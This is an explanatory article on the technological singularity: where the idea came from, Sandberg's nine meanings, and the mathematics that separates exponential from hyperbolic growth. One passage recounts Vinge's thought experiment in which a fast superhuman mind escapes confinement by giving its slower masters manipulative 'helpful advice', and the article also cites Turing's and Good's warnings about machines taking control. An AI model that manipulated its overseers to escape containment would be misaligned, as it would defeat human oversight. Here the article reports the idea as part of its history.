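# The technological singularity as a shift from exponential to hyperbolic growth, and its origins in Vinge, Joy and Hanson

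## What do people mean by a technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a predicted transition after which change becomes far faster or people can no longer foresee it. Most writers tie it to building machines smarter than people. The computer scientist and science fiction author Vernor Vinge made the term popular with his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), and others have since used it for different events. Some futurist writing defines it as a shift from exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, to growth in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

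### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. Division by zero is the simplest case. The function 1/x equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but has no value at x = 0. *The Socio-technological Singularity*, a Principia Cybernetica Web page that the systems theorist Francis Heylighen wrote in 1997 and revised in 2002, first defines a singularity in this narrow sense, as the point where an otherwise finite and continuous function becomes infinite, and then more loosely, as the point where mathematical modelling breaks down.

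Physicists use the word "singularity" for places where their equations fail, such as the centre of a black hole or the Big Bang. The edge of a black hole, the boundary that light cannot escape, is called the event horizon. Futurists have borrowed both ideas. Some definitions of the technological singularity draw on the infinite value at the centre, and others on the inability to see past the edge.

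In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that he chose the word "singularity" by analogy with both mathematics and physics. He took from mathematics the idea of a place where "some regularity property is lost", and added that nothing there need become infinite. He took from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know than what came before.

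### Two early statements

The idea that progress keeps accelerating is older than this use of the word "singularity". *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a history of such predictions, goes back to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration".

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word "singularity" in an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about how technology and the way people live were changing ever faster. Ulam wrote that this acceleration gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which life as people knew it could not go on.

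Later writers have built a good deal on that one sentence. It comes in a passage about von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science, and it contains no date or mechanism and no mention of thinking machines. Ulam does not make clear whether he or von Neumann used the word. Vinge quotes the remark and credits it to von Neumann, but thinks von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function approaches neither infinity nor any other single value. A hyperbola has a simpler kind of singularity, where the function does go to infinity. Both men were mathematicians and would have known the difference, though the phrase may have been only a figure of speech.

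*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, cites Alan Turing's 1951 warning that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The timeline attributes the first version of the runaway argument to the British statistician Irving John Good in 1959.

In a version from three years later, Good (1962) supposed that engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably build one equal to a human baby, and with a small further increase, one equal to the baby Newton. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good wrote that there would then be "an explosive development in science".

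Good gave the argument its lasting form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition Vinge quotes. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

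Good (1965) was nonetheless hopeful in tone. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good declined to describe what would come next, since ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good's argument only implies the repetition, in which one machine designs a second, the second designs a third, and so on. Good doesn't say how long each round takes or how large each gain is, so no particular growth curve follows from his argument. The rounds could come faster and faster, or the gains could shrink until the process stopped.

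Ulam described accelerating change and a break in history, but did not mention intelligent machines. Good described a runaway process driven by such machines, without calling it a singularity. Vinge's essay quotes both.

### Nine meanings and three claims

By the 2000s the word "singularity" had so many senses that Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, listed them in *An overview of models of technological singularity* and found nine.

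| Meaning | What happens |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | An intelligence greater than any human's comes into existence |
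| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge |
| Phase transition | The world shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance one in which artificial intelligence succeeds humanity |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings larger payoffs and more instability, up to a crisis after which the dynamics must be different |
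| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the point where acceleration turns into deceleration |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in a finite time |

Some of these readings conflict. The singularity is the moment when growth begins to slow on the inflexion-point reading, but the moment when growth has no limit on the infinite-progress reading. Sandberg adds that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. He complains that critics nonetheless take "singularity" to imply a mathematical infinity and then dismiss the subject as physically impossible. The accelerating-change reading is much weaker, since exponential growth is enough to satisfy it.

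The nine meanings can overlap, and Sandberg notes that many writers, including Vinge, use several at once. He sees three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and the intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. He credits the grouping to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 1998 had separated three claims in Vinge's writing. These are verticality, the claim that technological development will at some point become extremely fast; superintelligence, that minds far smarter than human ones will exist; and unpredictability, that people today cannot know what the world will be like afterwards.

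One of these definitions can hold while another fails, as in a model that Sandberg calls linear takeover. Suppose that human intelligence stays at 100 on some scale, and that machine intelligence starts at 10 and gains 5 points every year (the numbers are invented for illustration). The machines catch up after eighteen years and then pull ahead, so they become superintelligent, but their growth never accelerates. The yearly gain stays the same, and as a share of the machines' own level it falls from 50 per cent at the start to 5 per cent when they catch up. This counts as a singularity if the term means superhuman intelligence, but not if it means accelerating growth.

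Bostrom similarly asked whether extremely fast development and the appearance of superintelligence would count as a singularity if people could foresee the outcome fairly well. He called the question purely verbal, but worth settling to avoid misunderstandings. He also doubted that the outcome would be unpredictable. He thought one could predict with reasonable confidence that a superintelligence would spread through space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Another objection to making unpredictability part of the definition is practical, because people who believed they could know nothing about the world after the transition would have no reason to try to steer towards a good one.

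*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) is more conciliatory. It concludes that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century involve acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. This is true only if "careful" excludes a fair part of Sandberg's list, since neither the complexity disaster nor the inflexion point requires a superintelligence. The paper is more useful on what different authors think is accelerating: intelligence, computations per second for a fixed sum of money, economic output, or the pace of milestones in evolution and culture.

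*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) points out that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends entirely on the scale, because exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Defining the singularity by a growth curve therefore requires a named quantity and a unit, but intelligence has no agreed unit.

### The definition by growth curve

Principia Cybernetica Web has the clearest short statement of this definition. Heylighen describes scientific discovery as growing exponentially, with a doubling period of about fifteen years. But he argues that this period is shrinking because people communicate and process new knowledge more efficiently. The growth rate therefore increases, making the process "super-exponential, and possibly hyperbolic".

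Growth is superexponential when its rate rises over time, so that doublings get shorter. Hyperbolic growth is the kind in which the rate rises with the size of the growing quantity and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Infinitely many doublings can fit into a limited time. If the first took fifteen years and each later one took half as long as the one before, all of them would be over within thirty years. But as Ord stresses, a curve can grow faster than every exponential and still be finite at every date. Heylighen's argument that doublings are getting shorter therefore supports the claim that growth is superexponential, but does not by itself show that it is hyperbolic.

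Heylighen nevertheless goes on to the stronger version, which he attributes to Vinge. He writes that Vinge "would argue" that the doubling period will soon reach zero, so that an infinite amount of knowledge appears in a finite time and extrapolating from present understanding becomes meaningless. The supporting data come from a chart of about a dozen discoveries, on which the delay between discovery and practical use falls along a straight line that reaches zero in the year 2000. Heylighen warns that these are only a few data points. Inventions still take time to reach use, even though that year has passed. He also regards such models as metaphors that shouldn't be taken too literally, and expects a fundamental transition in the first half of this century without any actual infinity.

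Few other writers use quite this wording. Heylighen's later article *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* repeats the phrase, adds evidence that the speed of transmitting information has risen much faster than exponentially over two centuries, and names the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil alongside Vinge. Since Heylighen wrote both texts, they count as one source. *Making AI Inevitable* comes close when it describes how the term originated in mid-century as a name for the point where exponential progress "approaches something resembling a vertical limit". *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) turns a similar idea into a model in which economic growth and progress in AI look exponential now, but the same equations later produce a singularity at a finite date.

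Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* has a chart headed "Countdown to Singularity", and he calls the pattern in it exponential. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* argues that he misread his own chart and that the curve is a hyperbola, with a true mathematical singularity in 2029. It finds this date not far from Kurzweil's own, though the match is loose, since *The Singularity May Never Be Near* gives his date as around 2045. The latter paper also argues that the technological singularity is not a mathematical one, and that many of its proponents argue only for exponential growth, which never reaches infinity.

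People who take the hyperbola seriously rarely expect anything to become infinite, and Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field expects this. An exponential often describes the early part of a process well, until some limit bends the curve into an S. Ord thinks a hyperbola could be useful in the same way, fitting closely until the quantity approaches an upper bound. Growth that follows a hyperbola for a while but leaves it before the infinite point can be called quasi-hyperbolic.

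People disagree about what the infinite point means. A blog post, *singularity as phase transition* (2011), treats it as a sign that the system will switch to a different mode of operation before that date, and notes that this agrees with the idea of a prediction horizon. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) describes two competing readings. Either growth must slow down before the date because real systems are finite, or the date marks a coming technological shift. The second reading is common among writers on "Big History" (the study of the past from the Big Bang to the present). The curve alone cannot show which is right, and a prediction that appears to succeed is weak evidence. One estimate put the singularity of income per person in 2005, near the financial crisis of 2008, but the 2024 article calls the agreement a coincidence.

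Vinge's remark in 2005 that nothing need become infinite gives some reason to doubt that he held the view Heylighen credits to him, so that claim should be checked against what Vinge wrote. Two other writers belong in the comparison. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* magazine in 2000 warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger humanity. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, models the history of the world economy as a series of long periods, each growing at a roughly constant rate and much faster than the one before, and asks whether another such period is coming.

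## How does hyperbolic growth differ from exponential growth?

People often confuse exponential and hyperbolic growth because in both, the bigger something gets, the faster it grows. An economy that grows exponentially adds more output each year than it did the year before, but its percentage growth rate stays the same. If it grows hyperbolically, the growth rate rises too.

### Exponential growth

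Let x be the size of a quantity, such as a population or a year's economic output, and let x′ be the amount it gains per year at a given moment. The growth rate is x′ divided by x. Exponential growth follows the equation

x′ = kx

where k is a constant. Dividing both sides by x shows that the growth rate is k at every size. If the quantity starts at x₀, its size after t years is

x = x₀ exp(kt)

where exp(kt) stands for the number 2.718… raised to the power kt.

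The quantity has doubled when exp(kt) equals 2, which happens at t = ln 2 / k, where ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. At a growth rate of 3 per cent a year, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.03, or 23.1 years. The doubling time doesn't depend on the starting size, so growing from 1 to 2 takes as long as growing from a million to two million. An exponential eventually passes any given size, but it is finite at every date.

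### Hyperbolic growth

Hyperbolic growth needs one change to the equation:

x′ = kx^(1+e)

Here e is a fixed positive number, not the constant 2.718…, and the growth rate is now kx^e, which rises with x. If e = 1, the growth rate doubles every time x doubles. If e = 0.1, doubling x raises the growth rate by only about 7 per cent, for instance from 3 to 3.2 per cent a year. If e = 0, growth is exponential again.

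To find the date of the infinite point, it helps to follow y = x^(−e) instead of x itself. With e = 1, y is simply 1/x. As x grows, y shrinks, and x becomes infinite at the moment y reaches zero. The derivation takes three steps:

1. By the chain rule of calculus, y′ = −e x^(−e−1) x′.
2. Substituting kx^(1+e) for x′ cancels the powers of x and leaves y′ = −ek, which is a constant.
3. So y falls in a straight line, starting from x₀^(−e) and losing ek per year, and reaches zero at time T:

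T = 1 / (e k x₀^e)

The size at any earlier time t is x₀(1 − t/T)^(−1/e).

The product kx₀^e in the formula for T is the growth rate at the start, so the time left until the infinite point is 1 divided by the product of e and the current growth rate. Estimating e at half its true value therefore doubles the estimated time left.

The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, call such a singularity "movable" because its date depends on the starting size and is not fixed by the equation alone. They also point out that any positive e, however small, produces one.

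### An example at 3 per cent a year

Suppose three quantities start at size 1 and initially grow at 3 per cent a year. The first grows exponentially. The second follows a weak hyperbola with e = 0.1, whose formula is (1 − 0.003t)^(−10), and the third follows a strong hyperbola with e = 1, whose formula is 1/(1 − 0.03t). The table gives the year in which each quantity reaches a given size.

| Size | Exponential | Hyperbola, e = 0.1 | Hyperbola, e = 1 |
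|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.1 | 22.3 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 46.2 | 43.1 | 25.0 |
| 8 | 69.3 | 62.6 | 29.2 |
| 16 | 92.4 | 80.7 | 31.25 |
| 1,024 | 231 | 167 | 33.30 |
| Infinity | never | 333 | 33.33 |

Each doubling on a hyperbola takes the same share of the time that remains. With e = 1 the share is half, so the doublings take 16.7 years, then 8.3, 4.2, 2.1 and so on, for a total of 33.3 years. With e = 0.1 the share is 6.7 per cent, so the first doubling takes 22.3 years and each later one takes 0.933 times as long as the one before.

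A weak hyperbola therefore looks exponential for a long time. After 10 years the weak hyperbola is at 1.356 and the exponential at 1.350. After 50 years they are at 5.1 and 4.5, a 13 per cent gap that would be easy to miss in rough data. The difference is plain only after a century, when the values are 35 and 20. Someone who had measured the first few decades would have no good reason to prefer the hyperbola, even though it was the correct curve.

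People can also misread a strong hyperbola, though for a shorter time. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec describes a curve with e = 1 that rises very slowly at first, then for a while "might be mistaken for exponential", and finally goes to infinity.

### Double exponential growth

In double exponential growth, the growth rate grows exponentially. Suppose the rate starts at 3 per cent a year and rises by 3 per cent of its own value each year, so that it reaches 6 per cent after 23 years. The natural logarithm of a quantity that starts at 1 is then exp(0.03t) − 1. This is finite for any t, so the quantity is too.

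Its first four doublings take 17.6, 11.4, 8.5 and 6.8 years, and later ones keep shrinking toward zero. Shrinking doubling times don't by themselves prove that growth reaches infinity at a finite date, and these shrink too slowly for that. Once n is large, the nth doubling takes about 33/n years, so the total time depends on the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which has no upper limit. (The terms 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed 1/2, and so do the next four terms together, and the next eight.) Infinitely many doublings therefore take infinitely long.

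Ord gives a general rule for any equation in which the speed of growth depends only on size. The curve reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if the times taken by each small increase in size, all the way to infinity, add up to a finite total. The equation x′ = x log x, which produces double exponential growth, just fails this test, but it would pass if the logarithm were raised to any power above 1.

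This leaves only a narrow range of equations for growth that is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time. Moravec had also encountered these equations and found them hard to handle mathematically. Ord notes that Kurzweil thought a growth rate of x log x more plausible than a power of x above 1, because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

Double exponential growth lies between exponential and hyperbolic growth only in the very long run. It eventually overtakes every exponential, and every curve with an infinite point eventually overtakes it. Over any period that people could observe, however, a curve with an infinite point can be slower than a double exponential. The double exponential in this example reaches 1,024 in year 69, almost a century before the weak hyperbola does, and it stays ahead until the last instant before year 333,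 when its value has more than 9,000 digits.

Ord uses the wider term "singular growth" for all curves with an infinite point, including hyperbolas. In one equation that Johansen and Sornette discuss, the quantity stays finite at the critical date and only its speed of growth becomes infinite.

### S-shaped growth

Real growth runs into limits. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst added one to the exponential equation, which gives logistic growth:

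x′ = kx(1 − x/K)

K is the largest size that the surroundings can support. While x is a small fraction of K, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is almost the same as x′ = kx, so the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential. As x approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops, which gives the curve its S shape. The yearly gain is largest when x is K/2, but the growth rate falls from the start.

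Verhulst had resources such as food in mind, and Sandberg applies the same equation to knowledge. If the number of useful facts about nature is limited, each discovery leaves fewer for later researchers to find, and progress slows as the number discovered approaches the total.

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko changes the minus sign in Verhulst's equation to a plus. Growth still looks exponential at first, but then becomes hyperbolic and goes to infinity.

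The three curves are hard to tell apart early on. With K = 100, k = 3 per cent and a starting size of 1, the logistic curve reaches 2 after 23.4 years, the exponential after 23.1 and the plus-sign curve after 22.8. They reach 10 in years 80, 77 and 74. But in year 153 the logistic curve is at 50 and about to slow down, the exponential is near 100, and the plus-sign curve will reach infinity in less than a year.

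### Why growth leaves the hyperbola

Nothing physical can follow a hyperbola all the way to the infinite point. On the strong hyperbola in the example, the fortieth doubling would have to take about a thousandth of a second, and each later one even less. Ord shows that if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, however short, there is no infinite point, no matter how much each round adds.

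Matter and space also limit growth. Sandberg points out that even settlers spreading at the speed of light could reach a volume that grows only as the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential. Storing knowledge takes less space, but still some. He estimates that a system weighing one kilogram and measuring one metre can hold at most about 10^43 bits. Starting from a single bit, 143 doublings would reach that limit.

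Quasi-hyperbolic growth leaves the hyperbola when it meets a limit of this kind, and Yakovenko gives a simple formula for one case. On a hyperbola with e = 1, the size at time t is C/(T − t), where C is a constant and T is the date at which the size would become infinite. He replaces T − t with √((T − t)² + τ²), where τ is a cut-off time. Long before T, τ has little effect. The square root reaches its minimum, τ, at T, so the size peaks there at C/τ and then declines.

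With a cut-off of 3 years, the strong hyperbola in the example would reach 3.8 in year 25 and 7.4 in year 30, compared with 4 and 10 for the pure hyperbola. It would peak at 11.1 in year 33.3. Yakovenko chose a formula with a peak to fit figures for world population. Another kind of limit might produce a plateau or steady exponential growth at a high rate, and the hyperbola before the break could look the same in all these cases.

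The strong hyperbola has already grown 400-fold one month before it would reach infinity, so a quantity can increase greatly even if some limit stops growth shortly before that date. Ord notes that a hyperbola can cover a very large range of sizes even if it fits for only a short time.

Economists also use "quasi-hyperbolic" to describe a way of discounting the future, unrelated to growth curves, in which people give extra weight to immediate rewards.

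### Two readings of an infinite point

One view is that an equation that reaches infinity at a finite time must be wrong. The economist Robert Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, criticised models in which output rises in exact proportion to capital (machines, buildings, skills and anything else that people can accumulate). Such a model gives exponential growth if a country invests a fixed share of its output. Solow asked what happens if output rises slightly more than in proportion, as capital to the power 1.05. Then 20 per cent more capital yields a little over 21 per cent more output, a difference he thought might be too small to detect.

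Capital now follows the hyperbolic equation with e = 0.05. If the country invests a tenth of its output and its capital is worth about one year's output, as Solow assumed, output becomes infinite in about 200 years. Solow distinguished growth that eventually passes any limit from growth that does so by a particular date.

The figure of 200 years depends on his assumptions, under which capital initially grows by 10 per cent a year. If capital were worth three years' output, it would initially grow by 3.3 per cent a year and the wait would be 600 years. Either way, slightly increasing returns make output infinite and slightly diminishing returns make growth gradually stop, so the model gives steady growth only if returns are exactly constant. Solow saw no reason to expect that they would be. He meant the infinity to show that the model was fragile, and did not intend the calculation literally.

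In *On the Long-Run Evolution of Technological Knowledge*, the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen (2005) turned Solow's complaint into a formal test. They reject an equation for the growth of knowledge if it gives infinite knowledge at a finite future date. They also reject it if it gives zero knowledge at a finite past date, since an economy would then have had to take off with no knowledge.

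In the equation x′ = kx^φ, a growing quantity becomes infinite at a finite time in the future if φ is above 1, and was zero at a finite time in the past if φ is between 0 and 1. For example, a quantity that has size 1, is now growing at 3 per cent a year and has φ = 1/2 must have been zero 67 years ago. Only exponential growth, where φ = 1, avoids both problems. When Hakenes and Irmen add a growing population to the model, a path avoids both only if φ has an exact value or the starting point is exactly right.

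Sandberg quotes this test and rejects it, arguing that nobody should expect such an abstract model to hold forever. He compares growth models to Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which contain mathematical singularities but are still useful away from them. His objection seems right. The test rules out almost every simple growth equation, including those for slow growth, so failing it is little evidence against the hyperbola in particular. The hyperbola should be judged on whether it describes the years before the infinite point better than rival models do.

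The other view is that the equation may be sound until a new regime takes over. Johansen and Sornette write that singularities are always idealisations, but that they "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". They compare this to phase transitions in physics. In Yakovenko's example, one electrical property of a class of materials heads towards infinity as the temperature approaches a critical value, at which the material changes to a different state.

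Physicists can take such a material through the transition and measure it before and after. Nobody can do that with an economy's future, so Johansen and Sornette conclude more from the comparison than it supports. If growth has been hyperbolic so far, it must stop being hyperbolic before T. Exponential growth must also end eventually, but its equation gives no date by which it must. The hyperbolic equation doesn't determine whether the change will be abrupt or gradual, or what will follow. Johansen and Sornette expect friction and the finite size of the system to smooth the change.

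David Roodman's model in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), an article for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted the past well but predicted an impossible future. He concluded that any system whose growth rate rises with its size is inherently unstable. He thought such a system could explode or collapse, but that a mixture of the two was more likely.

### How to tell the curves apart

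On an ordinary chart of size against time, all these curves bend upwards at first and look much alike. Plotting the growth rate against size distinguishes them better. The growth rate between two successive measurements is the natural logarithm of their ratio divided by the number of years between them. A rise from 100 to 150 over 20 years, for instance, gives a growth rate of 2 per cent a year at a size of roughly 120. Repeating this for each pair of measurements produces one of the following patterns.

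| Kind of growth | Growth rate plotted against size |
|---|---|
| Exponential | A flat line |
| Hyperbolic | A rising line, straight if e = 1 |
| Double exponential | A rising line that gains the same amount with each doubling of size |
| Logistic | A straight line that falls to zero at the upper limit |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | A rising line that later flattens or falls |
| A series of exponentials | A staircase, flat within each period and higher in the next |

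With logarithmic scales on both axes, a hyperbola becomes a straight line with slope e. A comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should ask whether this slope is above zero, not whether it equals 1. Any positive slope makes growth superexponential, and if the slope stays constant, the curve reaches infinity in a finite time.

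A small slope is hard to detect, however. With e = 0.1 and a starting rate of 3 per cent, the quantity must grow almost fivefold before the rate reaches 3.5 per cent, which takes about 48 years. Errors in the data make detection harder, because small errors in two neighbouring measurements can cause a large error in the growth rate between them.

Other charts avoid some of this trouble. On a chart with a logarithmic scale for size and an ordinary scale for time, exponential growth is a straight line and superexponential growth bends upwards. A hyperbola also becomes a straight line if the time axis shows the number of years left before T, again on a logarithmic scale, but this requires guessing T first.

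Johansen and Sornette tried three dates spanning twenty years on the same population figures, and all three fits captured the recent acceleration. When they let a computer choose the date along with the other numbers, many combinations fitted almost equally well. Yakovenko instead plots 1/x against time, which turns a hyperbola with e = 1 into a straight line that falls to zero at T. Readers can then read the date off the chart, but the method assumes that e is 1.

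Plotting the growth rate against size requires no guess about T or e, but it does require enough measurements to distinguish steps from a continuous rise. Hanson describes economic history as a series of steps, with the growth rate level on each one. With only one measurement per step, the points would lie close to a rising line and could pass for hyperbolic growth. Several measurements within a single step would show whether the growth rate stays level or keeps rising.

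## What did Vernor Vinge mean by the Singularity?

Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of minds greater than human ones. He expected progress afterwards to be much faster, and hard or impossible for people to understand. His main essay on the subject, from 1993, describes the speed-up without giving an equation for it.

### The magazine column of 1983

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" in 1982, on a scientific panel. He explained his reasoning in a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He said that if anyone built a machine as intelligent as a human, things would very soon be different. The result would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from people.

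Vinge published the idea in January 1983, in a 900-word column for *Omni* magazine. He calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He thought the prospect already troubled science fiction writers, because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. He said a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between for its world to remain intelligible. In that passage he attributed the barrier to greater intelligence and didn't mention a growth rate.

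### The argument of 1993

Vinge gave the idea its full form in March 1993, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored. Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four ways in which this might happen:

1. Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
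2. A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
3. The links between computers and people become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge was more confident because there were several routes, and only one had to work. He called research on networks and on the links between computers and people "intelligence amplification". He thought it was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because it builds on minds that already exist. In his view, someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

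Vinge's evidence for the date was the growth of computing power. All the routes except the biological one depend largely on better hardware, which had improved along a steady curve for decades. But a hardware trend can at most show when computers will match the brain's raw power, not when anyone will know how to program them. Vinge accepted this. He expected the software to take "lots of false starts and experimentation", in which case self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

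Even the date when hardware would match the brain was uncertain. Vinge described an August 1992 workshop run by the supercomputer company Thinking Machines Corporation, where most participants thought that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority believed that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which could make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion. If computers double in power every eighteen months, then starting from 1992 they would close a thousandfold gap in 15 years, by 2007, and a ten-billionfold gap in 50 years, by 2042.

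The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years. Vinge therefore gave fixed dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) still stood by that schedule. His original thirty-year prediction expired in 2023 without a superhuman intelligence, but as of October 2026 the 2005 to 2030 range has a little over four years left.

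Vinge wrote that once greater-than-human minds drive progress, it will be much faster. He saw no reason why that progress shouldn't include the creation of still more intelligent minds, "on a still-shorter time scale".

Vinge supported this with a comparison to evolution. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world, which takes many generations. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thought that computers running such simulations at much higher speeds would bring a change as radical as the one that separates people from animals. He expected that developments once thought to be a million years away, if they happened at all, would probably happen in the twenty-first century.

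This comparison suggests that progress speeds up in steps. It is much faster under human thought than under natural selection, and faster again under machines. That pattern is closer to Hanson's series of exponentials than to a hyperbola, whose growth rate climbs continuously.

Ever shorter time scales could still lead to a point where growth becomes infinite, but only if the time needed to design each generation of minds shrank fast enough. Vinge gave no figures, so his argument doesn't settle whether it would.

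He also wrote that people would experience the change as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". The word "exponential" appears nowhere else in the essay, and he probably didn't mean it strictly, because computer hardware was already growing exponentially and he called that trend steady. He seems to have meant that the change would be extremely fast. He expected it to be quicker than any earlier technical revolution, and wondered what the world would look like a month or two later, or even a day or two later. He thought it might surprise the researchers who caused it, who could have been "just tweaking some parameters".

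Vinge thought that people would notice signs of the Singularity before it arrived. Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, until only a small elite still did anything productive. New ideas would also spread faster. When he began writing, he could easily think of ideas that took decades to become familiar, but by 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months. He admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

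Vinge believed that science fiction writers had noticed the problem first. They had once set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future, and they felt "an opaque wall across the future". In comments he later added to the essay, Vinge wrote that readers could sort space adventures by how their writers dealt with superhuman machines. Writers had various ways of denying that such machines were possible or keeping them away from the plot.

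Vinge wrote, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, he expected a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. So very rapid technical progress alone would not count as a Singularity in his sense, whatever the shape of its growth curve.

### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence, including a "weakly superhuman" mind that thinks like a human but much faster. He introduced this kind to answer the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could keep superhuman machines safe by confining them or building rules into them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner would live through a year in about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge thought that over a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner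 could surely devise "helpful advice" that led to freedom.

"Strong superhumanity" requires a better kind of mind. Vinge doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would produce a single human insight, though the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence imagined only the weak kind. He thought the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind. Strongly superhuman minds might exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem.

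The distinction between weak and strong superhumanity matters if the Singularity is defined by a growth curve, because only the weak kind has a natural measure. That measure is the ratio of the machine's speed to a person's, which can be plotted against time. Vinge's argument for faster progress rests mostly on weak superhumanity, since it concerns running simulations at higher speed, but his argument for the opaque wall rests mostly on strong superhumanity.

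### Hardware that stops improving

Vinge also described what people would see if machines never became intelligent. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work needed for each improvement. They would have very powerful machines but no way to improve them further. He thought people would probably regard this as a golden age, but that it would also be an end of progress. The biologist Gunther Stent had predicted a similar future in 1969.

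Vinge thought human designers alone could not sustain exponential growth forever. He expected that either hardware would become good enough to help create superhuman intelligence, which would then speed up progress, or growth would level off in an S-curve.

He didn't think governments could stop the first outcome by passing laws. In his view, every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets it first.

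### The discussion that Hanson organised in 1998

Vinge's idea attracted many enthusiasts but little close criticism. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson complained that conversations about it ranged too widely to examine any one topic properly. He invited 34 people, including Good, Moravec and Heylighen, to comment on Vinge's version. Those three did not comment, but thirteen others did, and Vinge replied to them. Then, from 6 to 20 September 1998, anyone could join a debate on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical technologies.

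The participants quickly settled the question of infinity. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford objected that a simple "resistive term", the mathematical equivalent of friction, can remove any singularity. Vinge agreed that nothing in his version had to become infinite. He liked the name "the transcendence", which another participant, Peter McCluskey, proposed. He thought the greatest weakness of "singularity" was its suggestion that something was going infinite, "which I certainly did not mean".

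Heylighen's claim that Vinge would predict infinite knowledge in a finite time is hard to accept, because Vinge had rejected that reading in 1998, four years before Heylighen last revised his page. Vinge also told Bostrom that extremely rapid development was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence.

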